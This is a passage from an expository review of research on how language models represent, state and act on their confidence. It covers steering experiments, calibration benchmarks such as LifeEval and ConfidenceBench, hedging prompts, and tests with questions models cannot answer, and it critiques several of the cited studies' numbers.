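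The sorting method accounts for part of the resemblance. The researchers classed an error as associated if it depended on the name at least as much as a typical correct answer did, and they acknowledge that similar attention patterns were therefore to be expected. They also corrupted the activations at the name and at the last token, two tests they had not used for sorting. Both tests changed the predictions strongly for correct answers and associated errors, and much less for unassociated errors, so the sorting alone is unlikely to have produced the similarity.

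An AUROC of 0.69 is better than chance, so a weak signal remains in the activations. The study covers only four kinds of fact in two fairly small models, and it didn't measure their stated confidence.

### Components that raise stated confidence

Classifiers can show that activations contain information about errors, but not how a model arrives at its stated confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network responsible by changing them and observing the effect. They used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with 3 billion parameters. The models first answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

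Just before a model writes its confidence rating, it gives every possible token a raw score, which the software turns into a probability. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average score of six low ratings, from 0 to 30, from the average score of six high ones, from 70 to 99. A large difference means that the model leans towards high confidence. They then replaced the model's wrong answer in the prompt with the correct one, changing nothing else, and selected the cases in which the difference fell sharply.

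Comparing the two versions of each case gave an estimate of how much each connection in the network contributed to the leaning. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the leaning. The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers and included attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process it at each token. Eight of the top ten components in Qwen, and seven of the top ten in Llama, were the same on all three sets of questions.

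Zhao and colleagues then changed only the top ten components while the model rated its confidence. Their steering method subtracted a fraction of the average difference in each component's activation between the original wrong answers and the corrected ones. The table compares the ECE at the best steering strength with that of Platt scaling, which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its stated scores with a formula fitted to answers already marked right or wrong.

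| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE with steering | ECE with Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA (facts about people and things) | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama, NQ-Open (questions from web searches) | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | Not reported |
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.016 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | Not reported |

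Results were similar on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, with ECE falling from 0.647 to 0.068 on PopQA. Platt scaling was more accurate in all four comparisons, but Zhao and colleagues weren't trying to find the best correction. The steering results show that these few components have a large causal effect on the stated number.

The components seem to raise confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and the results don't show that they detect mistakes. When the researchers replaced Qwen's wrong answer with the correct one, the leaning fell by 8.5 points. It fell almost as much, 7.7 points, with a different wrong answer of the same type, and 8.7 points with an unrelated phrase of similar length. Only about three of the top ten components were also among those that retrieve the answer, so the model may produce its stated confidence largely separately from the process that determines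 whether it is right.

It is also unclear how much the steered ratings would help a user find errors. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, and even a constant rating can have a low ECE. For Llama on PopQA, replacing the activations of the ten components with fixed averages lowered ECE to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. Moderate steering left a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146, which suggests that the fixed averages had removed useful differences between answers.

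### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared where Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B encode their chances of success with where they encode the confidence they state. Miao and Ungar asked the models for only an answer in one prompt and only a confidence rating in another.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that gives each activation value a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. In the base version of Qwen, a probe trained on the activations from before the model began its answer explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions. A second probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

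The directions for accuracy and stated confidence were almost at right angles (their cosine similarity was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, so this result suggests that the model doesn't derive its stated confidence from the accuracy signal. Because one pair of directions could miss a more complicated link, Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76° to 80°, about the same as for random sets.

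The relationship depended on the prompt and on how they calculated the directions. When they instead subtracted the average activations for low values from those for high values, the similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26 under the confidence-only prompt. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that signs of effort on a hard problem get mistaken for confidence. But their combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they say they read activations at the end of the prompt, so written reasoning can't have caused the reversal, although the request for a solution might have.

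They then tried to make the stated confidence match the accuracy signal. They used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of solving a problem, then added a multiple of the stated-confidence direction to the activations. They chose the multiple so that the stated confidence would, on average, equal the probe's estimate. On competition maths problems, expected calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

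This shows that researchers can control the stated number without retraining the model. But the improved calibration comes from the probe, and a developer could show users the probe's estimate directly. Training the probe also requires questions on which researchers have measured the model's accuracy, here with 50 attempts at each. Miao and Ungar tested steering on several kinds of question but report these calibration gains only for maths.

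### Is the uncertainty absent or unexpressed?

Miao and Ungar describe poorly calibrated stated confidence as a failure to read out a signal the model already has. This description fits arbitrary errors well, because semantic entropy recovers the model's uncertainty about them without training on answers labeled right or wrong.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 and was at or near the maximum 97.7% of the time. The spread of its first-token probabilities scored 0.701, and a classifier trained on its last-layer activations scored 0.805. The classifier's score is weaker evidence than the token probabilities' score, because such a classifier can learn to recognise questions that are hard for any model, as the self-evaluation experiments showed. The token probabilities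 involved no such training and still ranked answers much better than the stated percentages did.

When a model repeats an error consistently, the internal signal that its answer is wrong seems to be mostly absent. Cheang and colleagues found almost no trace of associated errors in the answer's probability and only a weak trace in the model's activations. When they trained Llama to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, compared with 33% when the training and test questions involved associated errors.

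*Too Consistent to Detect* reports that models often differ in which errors they repeat, and that adding a second model's activations made repeated errors much easier to detect. This is indirect evidence that one model may have information that another lacks. It doesn't prove that the first model has no signal of these errors, since a better classifier might find one.

Neither explanation fully accounts for CHOKE errors. The model has stored the right answer, but after the misleading prompt its token probabilities, and sometimes its repeated samples, show high certainty in a wrong one. Simhi and colleagues didn't train classifiers on the activations, so it is unknown whether the model had some internal sign of the conflict while it was answering.

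The share of errors each explanation accounts for depends on what people ask. In Cheang and colleagues' full set of statements, 16% of Llama's errors were associated, compared with about 29% for statements about the people with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages. These shares depend on where the researchers drew the line between the two groups, but the pattern makes sense, because a model has more links to confuse about someone when it was trained on a lot of text about them.

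Steering a model's stated confidence towards an internal estimate can correct overconfidence only in errors that the estimate detects. If a probe gives a misprinted birthday a 90% chance of being right, perfect steering will set the model's stated confidence to 90%.

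## What models say about their confidence, and whether prompts improve it

Most users have to rely on the confidence a model states. In tests from 2026, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from slight underconfidence to more than 25 percentage points of overconfidence, depending on the model and the questions. Rewriting the prompt is the easiest way to narrow the gap, because it doesn't require retraining the model or having access to its weights. Prompts can easily lower a model's average confidence, but there is much less evidence that they help it give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

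### Hard and easy tests

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, then tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. The models answered trivia, science, reading and logic questions, giving a probability for each option. They also rated ready-made answers, about half of which were false. Across all tests, mean stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

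This average combines opposite results. The models were overconfident when rating the ready-made answers and on the logic questions, of which they got 58.6% right. On the science and reading questions, every model except the small Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident. An easier mix of tests could have made the same models look underconfident on average.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the correct probability from US life tables by adding up the chances that the person will die at each age in the range. They can then compare the stated probability with the true one, whereas with an ordinary question they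 could only check whether the answer was right.

When the guess had to be within 1 year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When the guess could be off by up to 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%. People also show this pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

From the hardest version to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 points, but the models' stated confidence rose by only 46. When confidence varies less than accuracy, it tends to be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. If we draw a straight line between these two results, the models would switch from overconfident to underconfident at about 66% accuracy.

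Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence hardly changed with difficulty. It averaged 79.8%, but its guesses had a 53.0% chance of being right. The model's overconfidence rose by 0.996 points for every point that the best achievable probability fell, close to the one-point rise expected if it had stated the same number every time. For DeepSeek-R1, the rise was only 0.053 points.

The five reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer, did much better on LifeEval than the six ordinary chat models. Their guesses were only slightly better, so nearly all of the difference came from the confidence they stated.

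| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of stated confidence with true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Share of ratings that were multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

Reasoning may not be the whole explanation, because the chat group included older and smaller models, and the prompt asked both groups to work step by step.

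The hard-easy effect can appear even in a model with no bias towards high confidence. Suppose a model gets 90% of one set of trivia questions right and 50% of another, but can't tell which set a question comes from. If the sets are the same size, its best option is to state 70% every time. It will be overconfident by 20 points on the hard set and underconfident by 20 points on the easy one, with no overconfidence overall. This explanation doesn't apply to the chat models on LifeEval, where the prompt shows how hard the question is.

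Michael and colleagues kept only the questions for which every model gave a usable response, which reduced the logic test from 230 questions to 86. If the models were more likely to fail to give usable responses on the hardest puzzles, the results would understate their overconfidence. The researchers also discarded 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe". The models may have seen the life tables in training, but that would help them state correct probabilities.

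### ConfidenceBench and newer models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models, the newest from early 2026. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. The questions cover spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times. The prompt asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explained that 25 means a random guess among four options.

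The table shows some of the results. The last column is the Brier score each model would get if it always gave its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Test-taker | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
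| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best Brier score, which rewards both accuracy and good confidence judgments. Gemini 3.1 Pro got more answers right, but Claude Opus 4.6 matched its score because its confidence was more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was no more useful than giving every answer the same confidence, and Flash-Lite's was much worse than that.

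Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so we can no longer assume that every leading model is overconfident when it states a percentage. Newer models are not always better, since Flash-Lite scored worse than Google's previous generation.

On the supposedly unknowable questions, models usually gave 25% as their confidence but were right considerably more often. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence. Instead, some of the questions might have been easier to guess than intended, for example because the correct option was the most typical one. The category had only 50 questions, so a few easy ones would noticeably raise accuracy.

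The human result comes from one person, who had internet access and a minute per question, so it is weak evidence about people in general. The scoring also treats a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. Most refusals came on the questions about words in books and were due to copyright concerns rather than uncertainty. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, so a fair part of its score doesn't reflect its confidence.

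### Do weaker models overestimate themselves more?

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overestimate themselves the most. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) looked for it in four models. Each model answered 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

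| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 0.185 | 0.011 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 0.122 | 0.140 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 0.272 | 0.175 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 0.726 | 0.104 |

The least accurate model was the most overconfident, which Ghosh and Panday interpret as a Dunning-Kruger pattern. But Kimi K2 and the two Gemini models all had an average stated confidence between 95% and 100%. When models are all that confident, their overconfidence is close to their error rate, so the least accurate one has to be the most overconfident. This is the hard-easy effect again, but across models instead of tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 doesn't fit the claimed pattern, because it was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but also less overconfident.

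Kimi K2's accuracy is also suspicious. It scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, where a model picks the best of four endings for a passage and random guessing would score 25%. A capable model is unlikely to do so badly unless the software misread or lost many of its answers. If that happened, the 72-point gap is mostly a measurement error.

Some of the study's summary figures are also impossible. Ghosh and Panday say Claude Haiku 4.5 adjusts its confidence to the question, citing a standard deviation of 41.0. But ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 with a mean of 86.0 can't have a standard deviation above √(86 × 14), or 34.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported figure is 16.1, while the maximum for its mean is about 7. Either some ratings fell outside the scale or the calculation was wrong. The study is reasonable evidence that stated confidence still clusters near the top of the scale in some 2025 models, but its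 estimates for individual models need checking.

### Four things a prompt can change

A prompt can make a model hedge more often. It can also bring the model's average confidence closer to its accuracy, improve discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones), or make the model's wording match its internal confidence better. A prompt can change one of these without changing the others, so a study that measures only one can't show that the prompt improved the rest.

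Suppose a model answers 100 questions without hedging and gets 70 right. If readers take a flat answer as 95% certain, the model is overconfident by 25 points. A developer then tells the model to be cautious, and it puts "probably" in front of every answer. If readers take "probably" to mean 70%, average calibration is now perfect. But the wrong answers have the same "probably" as the right ones, so the AUROC is still 0.5 and readers still don't know which answers to check.

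The wording's agreement with internal confidence can also improve slightly, even though the model's wording does not depend on it. Suppose the model repeats 40 of its answers in every sample and the other 60 in half its samples. Its internal confidence is 100% for the first group and 50% for the second. The instruction reduces the average gap between wording and internal confidence from 29 points to 24.

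A prompt can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its overall accuracy without consistently making it a better guide to individual answers. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tests whether models can judge if one variable directly causes another. Asking a small Gemma 4 model to reason step by step lowered the ECE of its stated confidence on three datasets but didn't consistently raise the AUROC.

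### Early studies of asking for confidence

The view that prompting helps little originated in studies of models from 2023. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested different prompts, repeated sampling and ways of combining the samples on models including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Better prompts and sampling reduced overconfidence, and stronger models were better calibrated, but even the better confidence signals did poorly at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. In one comparison, the AUROC was 0.522 for stated confidence and 0.605 for methods using the model's token probabilities.

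Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that assistants trained with RLHF, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, usually gave stated confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Across three sets of factual questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) was often about half as large. They also asked the models for several candidate answers, with a probability for each. Jhang (2026) notes in *Hearsay or Fact?* that asking GPT-4 for four candidates instead of one reduced ECE on science questions and TruthfulQA but increased it on trivia.

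Ni and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in 2024. They asked four models to answer questions taken from Google searches and to label each answer "certain" or "uncertain". For 53% of answers from the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, the label matched whether the answer was right. When the researchers instead sorted the answers with a cut-off on the token probabilities, the match rose to 67%. Token probabilities also did better than the labels in the other three models.

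The two results are compatible. Tian and colleagues compared confidence scores as percentages, and RLHF tends to make token probabilities too extreme. Ni and colleagues chose their cut-off using questions with known answers, so it didn't matter whether the probabilities were too high overall. A developer who has such questions can use a badly calibrated score well, but a user with a single question needs an already calibrated percentage.

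The difference may also have shrunk. Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models and found similar ECEs, with stated confidence often slightly better calibrated. However, they measured the token probabilities after the model had written out its reasoning. If the reasoning already names option C, the probability of writing "C" next is high whether or not C is right.

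### Asking for confidence before the answer

Xu and colleagues tested several kinds of prompt on the same multiple-choice questions, which covered physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert levels. A plain prompt asked for an answer and a confidence rating. A "top-k" prompt, adapted from Tian and colleagues, asked for several best guesses with a probability for each.

For a third method, Xiong and colleagues asked a model the same question three times and weighted each answer by its stated confidence. If two samples give A with 90% and 80% confidence and the third gives B with 70%, A gets a combined confidence of (90 + 80) ÷ 240, or about 71%.

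The other two methods dealt with ten questions at once. The "quiz" prompt, which also served as the overestimation test, asked the model to answer the questions and then estimate its score. Answer-free confidence estimation, which Xu and colleagues proposed, asked the model to "estimate how many you can answer correctly" without answering any, and a separate prompt collected the answers.

| Average ECE over nine sets of questions, in percentage points | Plain | Top-k | Three samples | Quiz | Answer-free |
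|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 17.2 | 34.4 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 16.3 | 40.4 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 21.7 | 29.0 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

These averages are recalculated from the nine individual results because the paper's column of averages swaps the figures for Claude and GPT-4o. The paper reports that the answer-free method cut GPT-4o's error by 58.4% compared with the plain prompt, but that was Claude's improvement, and GPT-4o's was 43%.

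Sampling did worst, or nearly worst for GPT-4o on some subjects, probably because three samples are too few. When all three agree, the formula gives 100% regardless of the confidence the model stated. The top-k prompt helped Llama and Claude a great deal but barely helped GPT-4o. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) finds a similar pattern in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that answer questions about medical images. Only top-k prompts consistently improved the calibration of stated confidence, and step-by-step reasoning helped little or not at all. A top-k prompt may work by making the model consider alternatives, which leaves less probability for its first choice.

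Rewording a request seems to matter less than changing what the model has to do. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that stated confidence was fairly stable when the researchers reworded their prompts. Average robustness scores were 0.99 when they reworded the request for an answer and 0.91 when they reworded the request for confidence. Larger models were more stable than smaller ones.

The quiz and answer-free prompts are especially useful to compare because both ask for a score out of ten. Leaving out the answers reduced the average error by 10 points for Llama, 25 for Claude and 5 for GPT-4o. This fits the evidence that models become more confident in an option when it appears as their own answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing answers interferes with judging them, but say they don't know the mechanism.

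The method also made some results worse. Llama got about 90% of the college biology questions right, and its ECE on them rose from 1.4 points with the plain prompt to 17.1 with the answer-free one. Claude's rose from 4.2 to 17.1. Both models had become underconfident on an easy test. Their confidence still changed little with difficulty, so the method mostly lowered it on easy and hard questions alike. Only GPT-4o's confidence became clearly more responsive to difficulty.

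There was a similar swing on 100 questions from SimpleQA. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o stated 87% confidence on average and got 31% right. With the answer-free method, it stated 25% and got 36% right. That is a large improvement, from 56 points of overconfidence to 11 points of underconfidence. (The paper gives the second ECE as 6 points, but ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.)

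The main limitation for users is that the estimate covers ten questions together. A forecast of six correct answers out of ten can be accurate without showing which four are wrong. The results show better average calibration and, in GPT-4o, better recognition of hard sets of questions, but they don't show that models got better at telling individual right answers from wrong ones. A developer could use the method to decide whether a batch of work needs human review, but not to find the mistakes in it.

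### Hedging in ordinary language

Assistants rarely give percentages unless asked, so the more common question is whether they hedge in words. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that publicly available models were reluctant to express uncertainty even when they were wrong. When explicitly prompted to express confidence, the models still marked too many answers as certain, and on average 47% of their confident answers were wrong.

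More hedging helps only if the model hedges on the answers that warrant it. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) introduced the faithfulness measure, which compares how decisive an answer sounds with how consistently the model repeats it. They tested commercial models on two sets of short factual questions and found that decisiveness and consistency matched poorly. Their method for scoring decisiveness was also weak. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) compared its scores with human ratings of hedging phrases and found a correlation of only 0.21. A new scoring prompt and a different judge model raised the correlation to 0.67.

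With this improved scoring, Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets. When the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, average faithfulness ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The models often sounded completely certain even when their answers varied from sample to sample. Choosing the best of several simple prompts for each dataset raised the range to 0.50–0.62, though the exact wording made little difference. They then tried 12 more elaborate strategies on five of the models, including worked examples, step-by-step instructions, personas and promised rewards. The best of these raised average faithfulness by up to 0.08 more, but none worked reliably across models and datasets.

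The researchers' own method, MetaFaith, puts a system prompt, or standing instruction, before the user's question. The most effective version describes the model as highly aware of its own certainty and gives examples of hedging language. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 20 variants of this prompt, which performed about equally well. The table shows average faithfulness on PopQA, including a test in which the researchers removed the description of self-awareness and kept the hedging examples.

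| Model | Simple request to express uncertainty | Hedging examples only | Hedging examples and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

These are substantial gains for a change of prompt, and accuracy stayed about the same. Human judges preferred the MetaFaith responses to those from the simple request 83% of the time. Half to four-fifths of the improvement, depending on the model, comes from the examples of hedging language, and the rest comes from the description of self-awareness.

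The faithfulness score is hard to interpret because a model whose wording is unrelated to its internal confidence can score above 0.5, the benchmark for such wording. The benchmark is correct for a model that always sounds completely certain. Its faithfulness at each confidence level equals that confidence, and the average over all levels from 0 to 1 is 0.5. But if a model gives every answer the same middling hedge, with a decisiveness of 0.5, the gap between its wording and its internal confidence is 0.5 at the two extremes and zero in the middle. The gap averages 0.25, so the model scores 0.75.

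Uniform hedging can therefore match the highest MetaFaith score in the table, so the score alone doesn't show whether MetaFaith works that way. A correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence would be more informative, because a constant hedge would have none. With the simpler prompts, that correlation was weak in most of the models.

A prompt designed to improve one outcome can also make another worse. Liu and colleagues tested a method developed to improve calibration against the facts, which has a model list relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence. In GPT-4o-mini, it reduced faithfulness on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21.

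### Later tests on reasoning and frontier models

A score as low as 0.21 may partly reflect how researchers calculate it. If a model's answers cover all levels of internal confidence, even wording unrelated to confidence should score at least 0.5. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) point out that the average becomes unstable when some levels contain few or no answers. They adjusted the calculation to cover only the range a model uses, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

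Researchers later tested seven open models, five of them reasoning models, on difficult questions in maths, science, law and other subjects. They compared the confidence expressed in the wording with the model's internal confidence at each step of the written reasoning, not just in the final answer. The MetaFaith prompts raised accuracy but left average faithfulness, the match between the two, about the same on all three measures of internal confidence. The earlier gains therefore don't seem to carry over to long reasoning, although a user who sees only the final answer might still benefit if it is better hedged.

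Counting hedges can be misleading because a model can sound more doubtful without being any less certain internally. Gani and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with extra training on examples of reasoning, on graduate-level questions. The version with extra training wrote much more tentatively, with average decisiveness falling from 0.80 to 0.46. Its internal confidence, measured from token probabilities and activations, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89, and faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.53.

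Whether a model's words match its internal confidence also depends on how that confidence is measured. Across whole reasoning traces, the decisiveness of the wording had a correlation of 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities but only 0.10 with agreement between repeated samples. A prompt that improves the match with one measure may not improve it with the other, so any claim of a match needs to specify the measure.

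SteerConf, a method from 2025, prompts a model for its confidence under instructions ranging from cautious to confident, then combines the results. Miao and Ungar instead adjusted models' activations directly and obtained lower calibration error than SteerConf on every model they tested. Unlike prompting, both adjusting activations and fine-tuning a model to state its confidence require access to the model's internals.

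Jhang tested the most recent models, in 15 setups that include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model read a description of a scene and estimated the probability of a statement about it, then estimated again after receiving another piece of information. Some prompts asked for a single estimate, and others asked for five candidate estimates with a weight for each.

Asking for five estimates reduced the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale in every setup, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In some setups it also made the models less responsive to the new information, reducing the average shift in probability by as much as 13.7 points. Prompts can therefore still make current models sound less certain, but sometimes they also make the estimates less informative. The test can't show whether calibration improved, because its dataset records only whether the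 new information should raise or lower the probability, not what the probability should be.

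## Tests with questions a model cannot answer

A model can express doubt by declining to answer, and researchers can count these abstentions without asking the model for a confidence percentage or deciding what "probably" means. They usually ask questions that the model should not be able to answer and sort the replies into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A model with good self-knowledge would abstain on the questions it would get wrong and answer the rest.

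### Which questions test the knowledge boundary

A model may be unable to answer for several reasons, and the reason affects what the test measures.

| Kind of question | Example | Who knows the answer? | What the model has to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known answer | Is the universe infinite? | Nobody | People haven't settled the question |
| Invented subject | What did a made-up chemist discover? | Nobody, because the chemist doesn't exist | It has learned nothing about this name |
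| Event after the training cutoff | Who won last month's election? | Most people | The event is later than its training text |
| Obscure fact | When was a little-known botanist born? | A few people, and possibly the model | Its memory of the fact is weak or missing |
| Missing context | What is the total on an invoice with the total blacked out? | Whoever has the full invoice | The document doesn't contain the figure |

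Questions about obscure facts and events after the training cutoff directly test the limits of a model's knowledge, because correct answers exist and the main obstacle is what the model doesn't know. Obscure facts are the more demanding test, because the model will have learned some of them and can't do well by refusing every question.

Questions about invented subjects also come close to testing whether a model can recognise the limits of its knowledge. A model can pass by treating every unfamiliar name as fake, but it would then also deny that a little-known real botanist existed. Questions with no known answer are a less direct test, since a model can often recognise them from their wording without assessing its own knowledge. Questions with missing context mainly test careful reading.

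### SelfAware and its successor

Yin and colleagues built an early test of this kind, SelfAware, in 2023. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) describes its questions as subjective, speculative or scientifically unsettled, each with an answerable counterpart. Software scored 20 models by detecting expressions of uncertainty in their replies. The test therefore showed whether models recognised questions that nobody can answer, rather than gaps in their own knowledge.

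Şenol and colleagues designed a test, EHQ-3000, to cover those gaps. It has 750 questions of each of the other four kinds. In August 2026, they gave all 3,000 questions to 14 models without search or other tools. They excluded any reply that a model had reasoned about at length first, so the results don't cover the reasoning modes of current assistants. Software then sorted the replies by fixed rules.

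| Model | Abstained or hedged | Correct, unhedged | Wrong, unhedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86.1% | 2.7% | 11.1% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 10.3% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57.4% | 10.3% | 32.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.9% | 3.7% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 12.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.0% | 8.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5% | 7.2% | 65.3% |

The differences are large for models that all answered the same questions. But the software that sorted the replies was unreliable. Two people independently labelled a sample of 560 replies and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The software's kappa against the final human labels was only 0.41, mostly because it was bad at recognising hedges. Its kappa rose to 0.67 when it only had to separate restrained replies from unhedged ones.

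In that sample, the software understated the share of restrained replies by about 14 percentage points on average. The error was smaller for the Claude models than for the others, so the table probably exaggerates Claude's lead. With the human labels, the four Claude models in the test still had the four highest overall scores.

The models gave correct, unhedged answers to 23.6% of the obscure questions. Şenol and colleagues had chosen facts that models were unlikely to have learned, but they couldn't be sure the models didn't know them. The models also gave correct, unhedged answers to 4.8% of the questions about events after the cutoff, presumably by inference or luck.

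Models that did well on one of the three kinds of question about learned knowledge usually did well on the other two, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.95. Their scores on missing context had little or no visible relationship with their other scores. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented subjects and first on missing context, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first on invented subjects and eleventh on missing context. Fourteen models are too few to show that the two abilities are independent. Still, a company that picks a model because it doesn't invent citations should separately test whether it invents figures that are missing from a retrieved document.

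Only the missing-context questions had a check against blanket refusal. The researchers restored the missing detail in 259 of the documents and asked again. Across these pairs, the models abstained or hedged 96.6% of the time when the detail was missing and answered correctly 99.2% of the time when it was there. The other three kinds of question had no answerable counterparts, so a high abstention rate on them could reflect good judgment, general caution or both.

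### Reasoning models and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a wider mix of questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had unknown or outdated answers, and others rested on false premises, were subjective or left out necessary information. Larger models were little better than smaller ones at declining to answer. Extra training for reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average, and the decline also appeared in maths and science, which such training focuses on.

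This is compatible with the LifeEval results, in which reasoning models stated much better percentages than ordinary chat models. LifeEval only asked questions where a probability could be calculated, so it didn't test whether a model would notice that a problem had no solution. A model could be good at estimating its chances when a question makes sense and still work through a faulty question to a definite answer.

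*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models distinguish internally between solvable and unsolvable problems but don't explicitly refuse to answer the unsolvable ones. If so, at least some of these failures occur because the model doesn't use information it has. The *AbstentionBench* results date from mid-2025, however, and the size of the effect may differ in current reasoning models.

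### Three denominators for a hallucination rate

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and abstains on the other 10. Its hallucination rate is 40% if we divide the wrong answers by all 100 questions, 44% if we divide by the 90 it answered, and 80% if we divide by the 50 it didn't answer correctly.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong ÷ all questions | Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | Wrong ÷ questions answered |
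|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 40% | 80% | 44% |
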